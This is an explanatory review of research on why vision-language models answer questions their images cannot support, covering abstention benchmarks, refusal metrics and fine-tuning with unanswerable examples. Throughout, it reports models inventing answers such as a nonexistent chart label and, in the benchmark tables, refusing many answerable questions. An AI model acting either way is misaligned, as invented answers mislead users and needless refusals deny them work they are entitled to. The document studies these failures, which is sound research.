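# Why vision-language models answer unanswerable questions, and how negative training samples change refusal

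## Unanswerable visual questions and the competing explanations for why models answer them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People ask these models about photographs, charts, forms and scanned reports, and some of their questions can't be answered from the image. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested this with figures from scientific papers. On one chart, they blurred the label "Academic Funding" and asked about the blurred spot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, answered "Customer Support", which is not a category on the chart, and did not indicate that the label was unreadable. The same model described the intact chart correctly.

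A question is unanswerable when the image or document does not contain enough evidence to answer it. The right response is then to abstain, meaning to decline for lack of evidence. Researchers encountered the problem in text before images. According to *TUBench* (2024), which introduced a later benchmark for images, SQuAD 2.0 (2018) added unanswerable questions to the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 1.1. VizWiz (2018) collected photographs that visually impaired users had taken, and some of the photographs were too poor in quality to answer the question.

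Researchers have not settled why models answer such questions anyway. Some suspect that the training data contained few or no examples where the right response was to decline. Others point to the instructions in the prompt, the language of the training data, or what the model can detect in the image.

### How a VLM comes to give an answer

Most VLMs consist mainly of an image encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model takes in along with the words of the question. The language model then writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by computing how likely each possible next token is. Nothing in this process stops the model when the image doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. If a chart label is unreadable, there is still a most likely next word, such as the name of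 an ordinary budget category.

Developers train a vision-language model in stages. Pretraining uses very large collections of text, and of images with accompanying text, and teaches the model most of what it can recognise. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example inputs paired with the desired responses. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse responses to the same input to shift the model toward the better ones. Methods include DPO, ORPO and SimPO. A tendency never to decline could come from any of these stages. If every question in the SFT data has an answer, the model never practises declining. If whoever ranked the preference pairs preferred a confident guess to "the label is unreadable", preference training strengthens the tendency.

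### Kinds of unanswerable question

The simplest kind of unanswerable question asks about evidence that is missing. The text may be under a stain, outside the crop, or never on the page at all. Oamen and colleagues, for example, asked for the statistical significance of a difference in a bar chart that lacked the data needed to calculate it. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduced VeriOCRBench, a document benchmark that includes a subtler kind, in which everything on the page is legible but the calculation needs something the page leaves out, such as a currency or a unit. A question is still answerable if the missing information can be inferred. For example, a reader can work out a blurred number between 10 and 30 on an evenly spaced axis, and a model should too. Oamen and colleagues test these recoverable gaps separately and count a correct inference as a success.

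A false-premise question assumes something untrue of the image. For example, Zhou and colleagues asked about an "Economist's Commentary" that the document did not contain, and GPT-5 responded as if it did. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (2025) introduced the VRD-UQA benchmark, which takes real questions about multi-page documents and swaps an entity for another of the same type from the same document, such as 2011 for 2009. The change is small enough to read like an ordinary slip. A good response to a false-premise question can correct the premise instead of only declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues accept a response that clearly corrects the premise before going on, but VRD-UQA accepts only "No answer" and would mark the same correction wrong.

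An ambiguous question has several possible answers rather than none. If a form has three dates, a question about "the date" could refer to any of them, and the model should ask which one the user means. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) counts a question as answerable only if the evidence supports an answer unambiguously, so a question with several equally defensible answers is unanswerable.

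*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026) adds questions of taste, feeling or value, such as whether a room is beautiful, which no extra detail in the photograph would settle. These differ from the other unanswerable questions because a model that calls a painting gloomy has not necessarily misread anything. They are still one of the four categories in MoHoBench, the benchmark that Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. The other three are false premises, vague descriptions and questions that depend on context outside the image. A single refusal rate for the whole benchmark therefore combines refusals to give opinions with refusals due to missing facts.

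Multiple-choice questions can also be unanswerable because no option is correct. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* covers three such cases: the right answer is missing from the list, the options do not fit the question, or the image does not match the question.

Writing truly unanswerable questions is hard. Questions unrelated to the image are easy to produce, but models also spot them easily, as *TUBench* points out. Plausible questions often turn out to have an answer. VRD-UQA kept only 593 of the 2,176 altered questions generated for it. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) began its final audit with 4,066 candidates, and 926 passed. It had already filtered out questions whose wording revealed that they were unanswerable, because a model can sometimes identify these without looking at the picture.

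### Abstention and other refusals

A refusal is any response that declines to answer. It is an abstention if the model declines because the evidence is insufficient, and a safety refusal if the model treats the request as harmful. A model that will not name the pills in a blurred photograph might be doing either, and a benchmark that only counts refusals would score both as successes. Suresh and colleagues therefore sort refusals by their stated reason.

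A model can reject an invalid task for the wrong reason. When the prompt told models to check whether the task was possible, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the invalid tasks in VeriOCRBench, but it gave the right reason for only 7.25% of them. It also rejected 79.5% of the valid tasks. Under the same instruction, GPT-5 did reject the question about the Economist's Commentary, but its stated reason was that the text was illegible, when no such text existed.

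Some refusals give no reason connected with the image. *VisionTrap* (2025) lists 476 refusals and similar stock replies from PaliGemma, a Google VLM, and 245 of them are the sentence "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question." PaliGemma presumably learned this sentence in training, since it is unlikely to have composed the same wording 245 times. If so, a model can be trained on examples of declining and still refuse without showing that it has detected what the image lacks.

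Other responses mix refusal language with an attempted answer, such as "The label is too blurred to read, but it is probably Customer Support." Madhusudhan and colleagues detect abstention by searching for phrases from a fixed list, so a sentence like that could pass as an abstention. Under Suresh and colleagues' definitions, it would most likely count as an attempted answer, with a separate flag for the mixture. Refusal rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

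### Measuring abstention

Suppose a test has 100 questions that can be answered from the image and 100 that cannot. A model refuses 15 of the answerable questions and 70 of the unanswerable ones, and all 70 refusals cite the lack of evidence. Its abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, is 70%. Its false refusal rate, the share of answerable questions it refuses, is 15%.

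Precision is the share of all refusals that were warranted. The model refused 85 times and was right to do so 70 times, so its precision is 70/85, or 82.4%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.824 × 0.70 / (0.824 + 0.70) = 75.7%

Recall alone is easy to game because a model that refuses every question, though useless, has perfect recall on the unanswerable ones.

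| Behaviour on the 200 questions | Abstention recall | False refusals | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 70 unanswerable, 15 answerable | 70% | 15% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |

F1 penalizes a model that refuses everything less than one might expect, and it also depends on the mix of questions. If the first model refused at the same rates on 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, it would make 135 false refusals and 70 correct ones, its precision would fall to 34.1%, and its F1 would fall to 45.9%. VeriOCRBench has the opposite imbalance, with 1,600 invalid tasks and 200 valid ones, so a model that refused everything would have an F1 of 94.1% there. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two rates separately.

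None of these measures covers whether the answers a model gives are correct, so Madhusudhan and colleagues report accuracy on answerable questions alongside abstention on unanswerable ones. They also include a dummy system that always abstains for comparison. One part of their benchmark adapts problems from MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. On that part, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone under an ordinary prompt, answered 60.7% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable ones. When the researchers added a second agent that could approve or override each answer, abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 82.9%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell to 38.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

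### What counts as a negative sample

A negative sample is a training example whose correct response declines the question or corrects its premise. *JDocQA* (Onami, Kurita and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of questions about Japanese documents, gives every unanswerable question the same target response, a phrase meaning "not mentioned in the text". A model can learn that phrase as a stock reply without learning much about what made the question unanswerable. To correct a false premise ("this report has no commentary by an economist"), the model has to name what is missing, and the right wording changes with each example.

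People sometimes extend the term to a third kind of target, a plain "no", though "no" is the correct answer to "Is there a dog in the picture?" when there is no dog. *UNK-VQA* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) altered images and questions to make them unanswerable, but left out yes/no questions because an alteration often just made the opposite answer correct. For the remaining questions, annotators could decline with "I cannot answer", "I don't know" or "Not sure". Training on plain "no" targets may make a model better at denying absent objects, or merely more inclined to say no, but neither teaches it to decline when asked what a blurred label says.

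Two experiments that both add "negative samples" may teach a model quite different things, so a result for one kind of target need not hold for another.

### Four explanations and what they predict

If models answer unanswerable questions because they have seen too few examples of declining, then two copies of a model that differ only in those training examples should behave differently on such questions. One pair in Onami and colleagues' experiments did. *From Knowing to Abstaining* favours a version of this view, attributing the behaviour to training objectives that reward an answer regardless of the visual evidence and to language priors, the expectations about likely words that a model learns from text. *VisionTrap* is less committal, concluding that several VLMs are "either not trained or inherently unable" to handle unanswerable questions.

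Even if training on unanswerable questions makes a model refuse them more often, this does not show that a lack of such examples caused the model to answer them. The model may have learned only a refusal phrase or a general reluctance to answer, without becoming better at judging what the evidence supports. Higher abstention recall on kinds of unanswerable questions missing from the added examples, with few extra false refusals, would be stronger evidence of better judgment.

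Instruction-following failure is an error that comes from ignoring or misreading the requested task or output format. If this explains why a model answers an unanswerable question, the model could have declined but something about the prompt kept it from doing so, and changing only the prompt should change how often it abstains. This happened with GPT-5 on VeriOCRBench, where it detected 15.38% of invalid tasks under an ordinary prompt and 84.44% when the prompt instructed it to check first, while its false refusals rose from zero to 9.5%. The result is strong evidence that GPT-5 had much of the ability without further training, but weaker evidence of an instruction-following failure, because the ordinary prompt did not include the option to decline. A stricter test is whether a model still answers when the prompt instructs it not to.

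*PhantomFill* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison for language models, without images, that varies only the output format. The model gets the same document and question but replies in free prose, in a form whose fields allow "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in a form whose required fields leave no room for declining. If the model invents more answers on the last form, the format is responsible. Oamen and colleagues may have found a related pressure in GPT-5.2, which acknowledged blurred elements in 23% of its open-ended descriptions but only 8% of its answers to direct questions. They call this a "must answer" bias and think training for helpfulness may cause it, in which case it would be as much a result of training as of prompting. They concede that their benchmark cannot conclusively separate the pressure to follow instructions from the limits of a model's vision.

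Language-specific data composition means how much training data a model saw in a given language, and which tasks and responses that data contained. If a model saw thousands of examples of declining in English and hardly any in Japanese, it should abstain less often when the same question about the same image is asked in Japanese, and training on Japanese examples of declining should narrow the gap. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Onami and colleagues suspected pretraining when two of their models declined less often than the others after the same fine-tuning, and VRD-UQA tested 12 models and found that the pretraining strategy mattered more than the number of parameters. But models from different developers differ in much besides their data, and even a gap between languages within one model could come from poor reading of the script in the image.

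The last explanation is that the model fails to perceive what is missing. Large images take a lot of memory and time to process, so developers often shrink pages before they reach the encoder, which removes fine detail. If poor perception is the problem, sharper images should improve abstention without new training or a different prompt. *InSight-doc* (2026) compares two page resolutions using Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM from Alibaba. Doubling the resolution from 50 to 100 dots per inch raised the model's F1 on unanswerable questions from 44.5 to 57.4 on DUDE and from 48.5 to 55.9 on MMLongBench-Doc, two benchmarks of multi-page documents.

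The gain fits the prediction, but F1 doesn't show where it came from. At low resolution, the model may have invented more answers, or it may have refused more questions because the answers were too small to read. Only the second would be reasonable. Higher resolution can also help when the page doesn't contain the answer, since a model must be able to read the page's headings to tell that none of them introduces an economist's commentary. It should make no difference to subjective questions, such as whether a room is beautiful.

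## How often models answer unanswerable questions in benchmarks

In most tests, vision-language models try to answer more than half of the unanswerable questions, but the rates vary widely. One model refused 7.4% of the questions on one benchmark, while a different model refused 96.7% on another, with no sign that it had assessed whether they were answerable. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how researchers wrote the questions and prompts.

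### Tests with only unanswerable questions

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images. On average, the models refused 21.3% of the questions. QVQ-72B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team, refused the fewest (7.4%), and Meta's Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct refused the most (55.3%). Another AI model classified the responses as answers or refusals. Its judgments matched human ones in 91.43% of cases, while human annotators matched each other in 95.24%.

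One question is whether mostly locals or tourists visit a shop in a photograph. Zhu and colleagues count it as dishonest to reply that locals seem more likely because there is no American flag or English signage. By their standard, an honest reply is that the photograph shows the shopfront but not the visitors. The reply they call dishonest is a guess, but it is hedged and gives its evidence, and some users would prefer it. Guessing here is a much milder failure than inventing a label for a blurred part of a chart.

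The average would probably be higher on a less selective set of questions, because Zhu and colleagues ran five strong models on every candidate question and kept only the questions that at least three models tried to answer. QVQ and Llama were both among the five, so the filter alone doesn't explain why one refused so much more often than the other.

The mix of questions also affects refusal rates. About a third of MoHoBench's questions (3,983) ask for opinions or philosophical judgments, and most models refused fewer than 5% of these. A model that answered all the opinion questions and refused everything else would have an overall refusal rate of only 67%. Llama-3.2-90B and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Vision had the two highest overall refusal rates, partly because each refused more than 30% of the opinion questions.

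Larger models did not reliably refuse more often. Among non-OpenAI models, the correlation between size and refusal rate was 0.46, so size accounted for about 21% of the variation. Phi-3.5-Vision, with 4.2 billion parameters, refused 30% of the questions, about four times the rate of QVQ, which has 72 billion.

Zhu and colleagues also degraded 250 of the images and repeated 1,000 questions about them with five models. Adding random noise to the pixels generally made the models refuse less often, although they should have refused more often if they had detected the loss of detail. Lowering the contrast made some models refuse more often and others slightly less. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a noisy image still contains enough recognisable pattern to make a model overconfident. That would fit the idea that models fail to detect what is missing, but this is weak support, because many MoHoBench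 questions would be unanswerable even with a perfect image.

### Tests that include answerable questions

MoHoBench has no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on it. TUBench has 1,203 answerable questions and 1,151 unanswerable ones about photographs, tables, geometry diagrams and screenshots of code. One screenshot shows a program that prints either "Hello" or "World" depending on how a variable compares with a random number, so nobody can tell from the code which word will appear.

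The test covered 28 models, and the prompts offered "unanswerable" as a possible reply. Even so, 17 of the 21 open models had an average F1 below 30%, and some treated every question as answerable. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest average F1, at 60.5%.

*TUBench* compares that result with a guessing baseline of 65.4% F1 and concludes that current models cannot reliably tell whether a question is answerable. The comparison is a little unfair because the baseline calls every question unanswerable, which F1 penalises only lightly. Gemini 1.5 Flash classified 66.9% of the questions correctly, against 51.4% for guessing, which is clearly better than chance but still leaves a third of the questions wrong.

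Models recognized some kinds of missing evidence much more often than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly classified 50% of questions about hidden objects, such as whether all five people cutting a ribbon are wearing black shoes when three pairs of shoes are hidden from view. Its accuracy was 36.2% when the evidence lay outside the frame, for example when the question was whether a building has fewer than five floors and the photograph cut off its top. It was right on 87.1% of questions for which the image gave no indication either way, such as whether the ribbon-cutting was for a new school.

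GPT-4o could evidently decline to answer under this prompt, so a general inability to say "unanswerable" doesn't explain its errors on the hidden shoes. More likely, it failed to detect that the shoes were hidden, or inferred them from the visible ones.

Newer models have not clearly improved at declining unanswerable questions. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports TUBench results for two models from Alibaba's later Qwen3-VL series. Their average F1 scores were 42.7% and 40.3%, below GPT-4o's 52.2%, and their F1 was only about 10% on geometry problems with a necessary condition removed. Yet both did better than GPT-4o (about 60%, against 48.6%) on a stricter measure that also requires the right answer to each answerable question, so they had improved at answering but not at declining.

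Models released in 2026 also answer most unanswerable questions when the prompt doesn't hint that they can decline. On VAD-R, the benchmark introduced in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 22.5% of the unanswerable questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 11.9%. Both are among their developers' smaller models, so the largest ones may do better. Oamen and colleagues likewise found that models differ substantially in whether they acknowledge missing evidence in scientific figures.

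### Documents and retrieved evidence

A long document contains many plausible wrong answers. If a report gives revenue for 2011 and the question asks about 2009, the page with the 2011 figure looks highly relevant and contains a plausible number. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* introduces the VRD-UQA benchmark to test this problem. It alters questions by replacing an entity with another, which may come from a different page or a different kind of element. A VLM then checks that the new question is unanswerable.

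The benchmark measures how accurately 12 models detect the altered questions, both for single pages and for whole documents. Whole documents should be harder, since a model has to rule out every page before saying that the answer is absent. Current models are limited at this task, according to the study, which also compares kinds of alteration and tests several additions to the prompt, such as a warning that the question may be unanswerable. One weakness is that the VLM doing the checking may make the same mistakes as the models under test. If it overlooks an answer in a footnote, the benchmark will penalise a model that finds it.

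Other systems get their evidence from a search. In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with retrieved passages or images and told them to rely only on that material. Each of the 2,775 samples in their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, comes with correct evidence and with distractors, which are related items that do not contain the answer. A model should answer when it receives the correct evidence and refuse when it receives only distractors.

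Moratelli and colleagues kept only the questions that four open models all got wrong without the evidence, to make sure the questions required it. They also removed any distractor that helped one of those models reach the right answer. After all the checks, 5.1% of the original samples remained. The table gives results for six of the 19 models with published scores.

| Model | Correct answers with correct evidence | Refusals with correct evidence | Refusals with distractors only |
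|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 61.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 54.9% | 3.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 13.7% |

Claude Opus 4 scores far better than GPT-5 in the last column, but it also refused 41.7% of the questions when given the correct evidence, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the refusal rate was 47 to 50 percentage points higher with distractors than with correct evidence. These three models therefore seem to differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish correct evidence from distractors. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B the difference was under 9 points, so its refusals depended very little on which evidence it was given.

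Refusals also depended on whether the distractors were text or images. Moratelli and colleagues took 266 questions whose correct evidence was an image and added distractors. The correct image was always present, so refusing was never the right response. The open model Keye-1.5-8B refused 82.8% of the questions with text distractors. With image distractors, it refused 19.2% and gave wrong answers to 71.4%. Misleading text apparently drew the model's attention away from the image.

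Adding distractors mostly produced more wrong answers. When the number of distractors rose from one to ten, with the correct evidence still included, the open model Ovis2-16B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 35.9% and its wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 57.6%. Mistral-Small-3.1's accuracy roughly halved, while its refusals increased only from 52.0% to 55.9%.

### Refusals without recognition

*VisionTrap* shows how a high refusal rate can be meaningless. The benchmark has 300 images of surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional characters, with five questions about each image. One image shows a mechanical horse, and one question is what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The prompt told models to return 5 if their answer resembled one of several uncertain replies, such as "It is not known."

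When the prompt listed no answer options, LLaVA-7B, an open model, refused 96.7% of the unanswerable questions by returning 5, the highest rate of the four models in the main comparison. It also returned 5 for 97.2% of 1,000 answerable questions about ordinary photographs, so its refusals did not indicate whether a question had an answer.

The prompt may explain LLaVA's near-perfect score. Even without answer options, it told the model to "just write the option number", and the only number it mentioned was 5. LLaVA could have followed the format and ignored the question. When four answer options were added, its refusal rate fell to between 0% and 4%, and it mostly picked the first option. *VisionTrap* also concludes that LLaVA misunderstood the task. This looks like a failure to follow instructions that happened to produce the rewarded response when there were no options.

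PaliGemma's refusals are no better as evidence. For 245 of 500 questions, it gave a stock sentence about not being trained to answer, which could apply to any question. Another 138 justifications were "The answer is uncertain.", which matches an example in the prompt word for word. Sixteen were "The answer is not a question.", which makes no sense as a reason. Without PaliGemma's refusal rate on answerable questions, these refusals cannot show whether it was responding to anything missing from the images.

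The stock sentence also doesn't show what PaliGemma's training lacked, because the model can repeat a sentence about its training without access to any record of the training data.

Gemini 2.5 Flash separated the two sets much better, refusing about 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones. But the answerable questions came with ordinary photographs and the unanswerable ones with surreal images and fictional characters, so a model could achieve some of that gap by detecting strange images.

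Some of the failures in *VisionTrap* are also debatable. One of the justifications it lists from models that chose to answer is "Goldfish do not have dreams that can be decoded". A model that writes this has recognised the false premise, even if it did not return the number 5.

### Clues that reveal the right response

A benchmark may be easier than it appears if the question or the image alone reveals whether to abstain. *From Knowing to Abstaining* checked four benchmarks for such shortcuts. The researchers ran each question through Qwen2.5-VL-7B without its image and recorded the model's hidden state, the numbers it had computed just before it would start to reply. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the question was answerable, and tested it on examples it had not seen. They did the same with each image alone. If neither the question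 nor the image alone reveals whether the question is answerable, both probes should be right about half the time.

| Benchmark or part of it | Accuracy from question alone | Accuracy from image alone |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, all questions | 90.17% | 54.37% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 99.84% | 57.40% |
| MM-UPD, options do not fit the question | 98.10% | 50.00% |
| MM-UPD, image does not match the question | 50.01% | 74.71% |
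| TUBench, all questions | 68.71% | 60.88% |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.93% | 50.13% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.00% | 99.67% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.04% | 52.59% |
| VAD-R | 48.22% | 47.56% |

In MM-UPD, the multiple-choice benchmark from *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, the worst leak is in the questions whose correct option has been removed. Recognising that the correct option is missing should require the image, but the probe could almost always do it from the text alone, because removing the option left traces there. The probe's 98.10% on questions whose options do not fit is less of a problem, because a careful reader can also spot these without the image, for example when a question asks how many cars there are and all the options are colours.

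TUBench makes questions about tables unanswerable by covering a cell that contains necessary information. The answerable tables have no covered cells, so the image alone reveals whether a question is answerable. VAD-R shows no such leak, although its low score for questions alone is partly because the researchers had already used a similar probe to discard the most predictable questions.

These results do not mean that the published scores are inflated to the same extent, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the models in the benchmark tests had none. *TUBench* also checked its tables directly by testing proprietary models on 168 original answerable tables and on versions with an irrelevant cell covered. The models did about equally well on both, so they were not treating a covered cell as a sign that the question was unanswerable.

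How researchers construct the questions can change the scores a great deal. *TUBench* took 50 unanswerable questions about photographs, and GPT-4o recognised 60% of them as unanswerable. It recognised 98% when the researchers replaced the photographs with random ones, and 88% when they used hand-picked photographs of similar scenes.

Shortcuts are a more serious problem in training data, because the model learns from the labels. A model fine-tuned on tables like TUBench's could learn to refuse whenever a cell is covered. On new tables of the same kind, it would have high abstention recall and few false refusals, as would a model with better judgment. But it would also refuse an answerable question about a table with a coffee stain in an irrelevant corner. To catch this, researchers need answerable test examples with the same visible damage as the unanswerable ones.

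*DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) found that up to 70% of the questions in some ordinary benchmarks can be answered without the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that standard benchmark scores often fall less than expected when researchers substantially weaken or remove the relevant visual evidence. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model would notice when an image lacks the information needed to answer.

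### Why these tests cannot identify the cause

*VisionTrap* attributes the failures it measured to training on large datasets in which every question has an answer. Zhu and colleagues think that architecture and alignment strategies (the training that shapes a model's behaviour) matter more than model size. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing finished models doesn't test either.

Llama-3.2-90B had a refusal rate of 55.3%, compared with 7.4% for QVQ-72B. Llama-3.2-90B may have refused more often because its training included more examples of declining, because its preference training favoured caution, or because it was more reluctant to give opinions for some other reason. Researchers cannot attribute the difference to a lack of negative samples without knowing how many each model had seen, and most developers do not disclose their full training mixtures.

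## Training the same model with and without unanswerable examples

Undisclosed training data matters less when researchers fine-tune two identical copies of a model and include unanswerable questions in the data for only one. Any later difference between the copies comes from those questions or from chance.

In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked a video model whether there was a cat in a clip that had none, and it correctly said no. When they asked what breed the cat was, it made up an answer. They conclude that such models fail to refuse mainly because nobody trained them to. The example shows that the model could detect that there was no cat, but only an experiment that adds unanswerable examples to the training data can show whether they would have helped.

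A complete experiment needs three versions of the model: the original, a copy fine-tuned only on answerable questions, and a copy fine-tuned on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Without the second, researchers can't tell whether a change comes from the unanswerable questions or from fine-tuning in general. Several of the studies below leave one version out.

### JDocQA

Onami and colleagues built JDocQA from 5,504 Japanese PDF documents, mainly pamphlets, slides and reports from ministries and local governments. Their 43 annotators wrote 11,600 questions, including some whose answers were not in the document. About half of the questions are open-ended, and the rest ask for a yes or no, a fact or a number.

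The paper's text reports 1,000 unanswerable questions and 1,788 questions that need several pages, but its table of statistics reverses these numbers. The table is almost certainly right, because the introduction matches it and the published scores are consistent only if about 15% of the validation and test questions are unanswerable. That is close to 1,788 out of 11,600 (15.4%) and far from 1,000 out of 11,600 (8.6%).

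Onami and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on all the training questions and once without the unanswerable ones. Nine of the models were language models that read only the PDFs' text. They trained the only VLM, a Japanese version of InstructBLIP, separately with whole-page images, crops of the region containing the evidence, and blank white images. They scored every model on the full test set and on the answerable questions alone. Short answers had to match the reference exactly, apart from trivial differences. They scored open-ended answers with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the reference.

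The table gives average test scores for six of the language models and for InstructBLIP. "With" and "without" indicate whether the training data included unanswerable questions.

| Model | Full test set, with | Full test set, without | Answerable only, with | Answerable only, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Instruct-7B | 29.56 | 26.25 | 28.66 | 29.75 |
| StableLM-Base-7B | 29.71 | 25.68 | 28.33 | 29.21 |
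| OpenCALM-7B | 18.33 | 16.95 | 17.53 | 17.97 |
| rinna-4B | 23.02 | 23.01 | 21.17 | 25.95 |
| PLaMo-13B | 20.33 | 21.11 | 18.35 | 24.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.01 | 28.25 | 25.70 | 30.57 |
| InstructBLIP, blank image | 26.92 | 23.13 | 25.12 | 26.45 |
| InstructBLIP, whole page | 27.44 | 25.01 | 25.74 | 28.52 |
| InstructBLIP, cropped evidence | 27.87 | 29.00 | 27.99 | 27.79 |

StableLM-Instruct scored 3.3 points higher on the full test set when its training included unanswerable questions, but 1.1 points lower on the answerable ones. Most of the other models also did better on unanswerable questions and worse on answerable ones, and for some the losses outweighed the gains. The paper lists OpenCALM, weblab-10B and Llama-2 as the models that did not gain on the full set, but its results show that OpenCALM gained 1.4 points and that the third model to lose points was PLaMo.

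The short-answer percentages can be converted to question counts, since the test set has 555 short-answer questions, 59 of them unanswerable. Trained with unanswerable examples, StableLM-Instruct got 29 of the 59 unanswerable questions and 165 of the 496 answerable ones right. Trained without such examples, it got none of the unanswerable questions and 180 of the answerable ones right. Including the examples therefore gained it 29 correct responses on unanswerable questions and lost it 15 on answerable ones. PLaMo gained 27 and lost 48.

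Whether the training raises a model's score therefore depends on how many of the test questions are unanswerable. At StableLM-Instruct's rates, the gain and the loss on short-answer questions would cancel out if about 6% of those questions were unanswerable. Below that share, the training would have lowered the model's score.

### The fixed sentence in JDocQA

None of the nine language models trained without unanswerable questions answered any of the 59 correctly. This probably reflects the scoring as much as the models, because the only response counted as correct was JDocQA's fixed sentence, "not mentioned in the text", which these models had never been trained to produce.

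The prompt apparently didn't help them either. The format instructions that Onami and colleagues quote include "please answer in Yes/No form" and a request to answer with numerical information from the document. None of them lists the fixed sentence as an option. A model that replied "the document does not give this figure" would have scored zero, the same as one that invented the figure.

Part of the gap may therefore come from format. Measuring that part would require reading the responses and counting refusals in any wording. One published example does show a difference beyond format. The model trained on all the questions replied that the document didn't contain the answer, while the model trained without the unanswerable ones made up an answer. But the human evaluation, which covered 100 open-ended questions, included only models trained on all the questions. The models trained without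 unanswerable questions probably declined very rarely in their own words, since they were fine-tuned only on answers, but the scores can't confirm that.

The models that did learn the refusal sentence also used it too often. All but OpenCALM and weblab-10B, which used it less, gave it for around 20% or more of the questions, when about 15% were unanswerable. If they caught about half of the unanswerable questions, as StableLM-Instruct did, more than half of their refusals were false. Refusing at random at the same rate would have caught only about a fifth of the unanswerable questions, so the models had learned something about when to decline, though not very much.

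A smaller weakness is that Onami and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions without replacing them, so the second group also trained on less data.

### What JDocQA shows about images

With whole-page images, InstructBLIP followed the general pattern. Training with unanswerable examples raised its full score from 25.01 to 27.44 and lowered its score on answerable questions from 28.52 to 25.74. On the short-answer questions, it gained 36 correct refusals and lost 28 correct answers.

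However, InstructBLIP scored almost as well with a blank image (26.92) as with the real page (27.44), so it was getting most of its answers from the extracted text. JDocQA is therefore good evidence that models can learn to decline when a text lacks the answer, but much weaker evidence that they can learn to notice what is missing from a picture.

The result seems to reverse on the cropped images, where InstructBLIP scored 27.87 with unanswerable training examples and 29.00 without them. The 29.00 is probably a mistake, so I don't count this as evidence against the training.

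That copy scored higher on the full set than on the answerable questions alone (27.79), so it must have done better on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones. The counts imply that it produced the fixed sentence for 32 of the 59 unanswerable questions, although the sentence was not in its training data. The copies trained the same way with whole pages and blank images never produced it. If the cropped copy had also scored zero on the unanswerable questions, its full score would have been about 24.4, and the training would have helped here too.

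### Multiple-choice questions in MM-UPD

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* is less strict about the exact wording of a refusal. It accepts "none of the above", "I cannot answer", and in some cases the correct answer missing from the options, given in the model's own words. In its benchmark, MM-UPD, 820 questions lack the correct option, 919 have the options from another question, and 356 come with an unrelated image.

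Every unsolvable question has an ordinary counterpart, and the main measure, dual accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. A model that always declines or never declines scores zero. Dual accuracy can't exceed accuracy on the ordinary questions, so a model that is bad at those also scores low.

The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, on 10,000 examples made from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs. Of these, 60% were ordinary questions, 20% had the correct option removed, and 20% had the wrong image. If the prompt offered no option for declining, the target response was "I cannot answer." They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

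The table gives dual accuracy for the untuned model with a plain prompt, the untuned model with instructions for rejecting a bad question, and the fine-tuned model.

| Model and problem | Untuned | Untuned, with instruction | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, correct option missing | 18.3% | 38.8% | 47.6% |
| 13B, options do not fit | 31.4% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 13B, wrong image | 29.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% |
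| 34B, correct option missing | 53.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% |
| 34B, options do not fit | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.3% |
| 34B, wrong image | 53.4% | 72.5% | 70.2% |

Fine-tuning beat the plain prompt everywhere, by about 29 percentage points for the smaller model. But the instruction alone achieved most of that gain for the smaller model, and for the larger one it did slightly better than fine-tuning on wrong images. Much of the apparent new ability in the last column therefore required no training.

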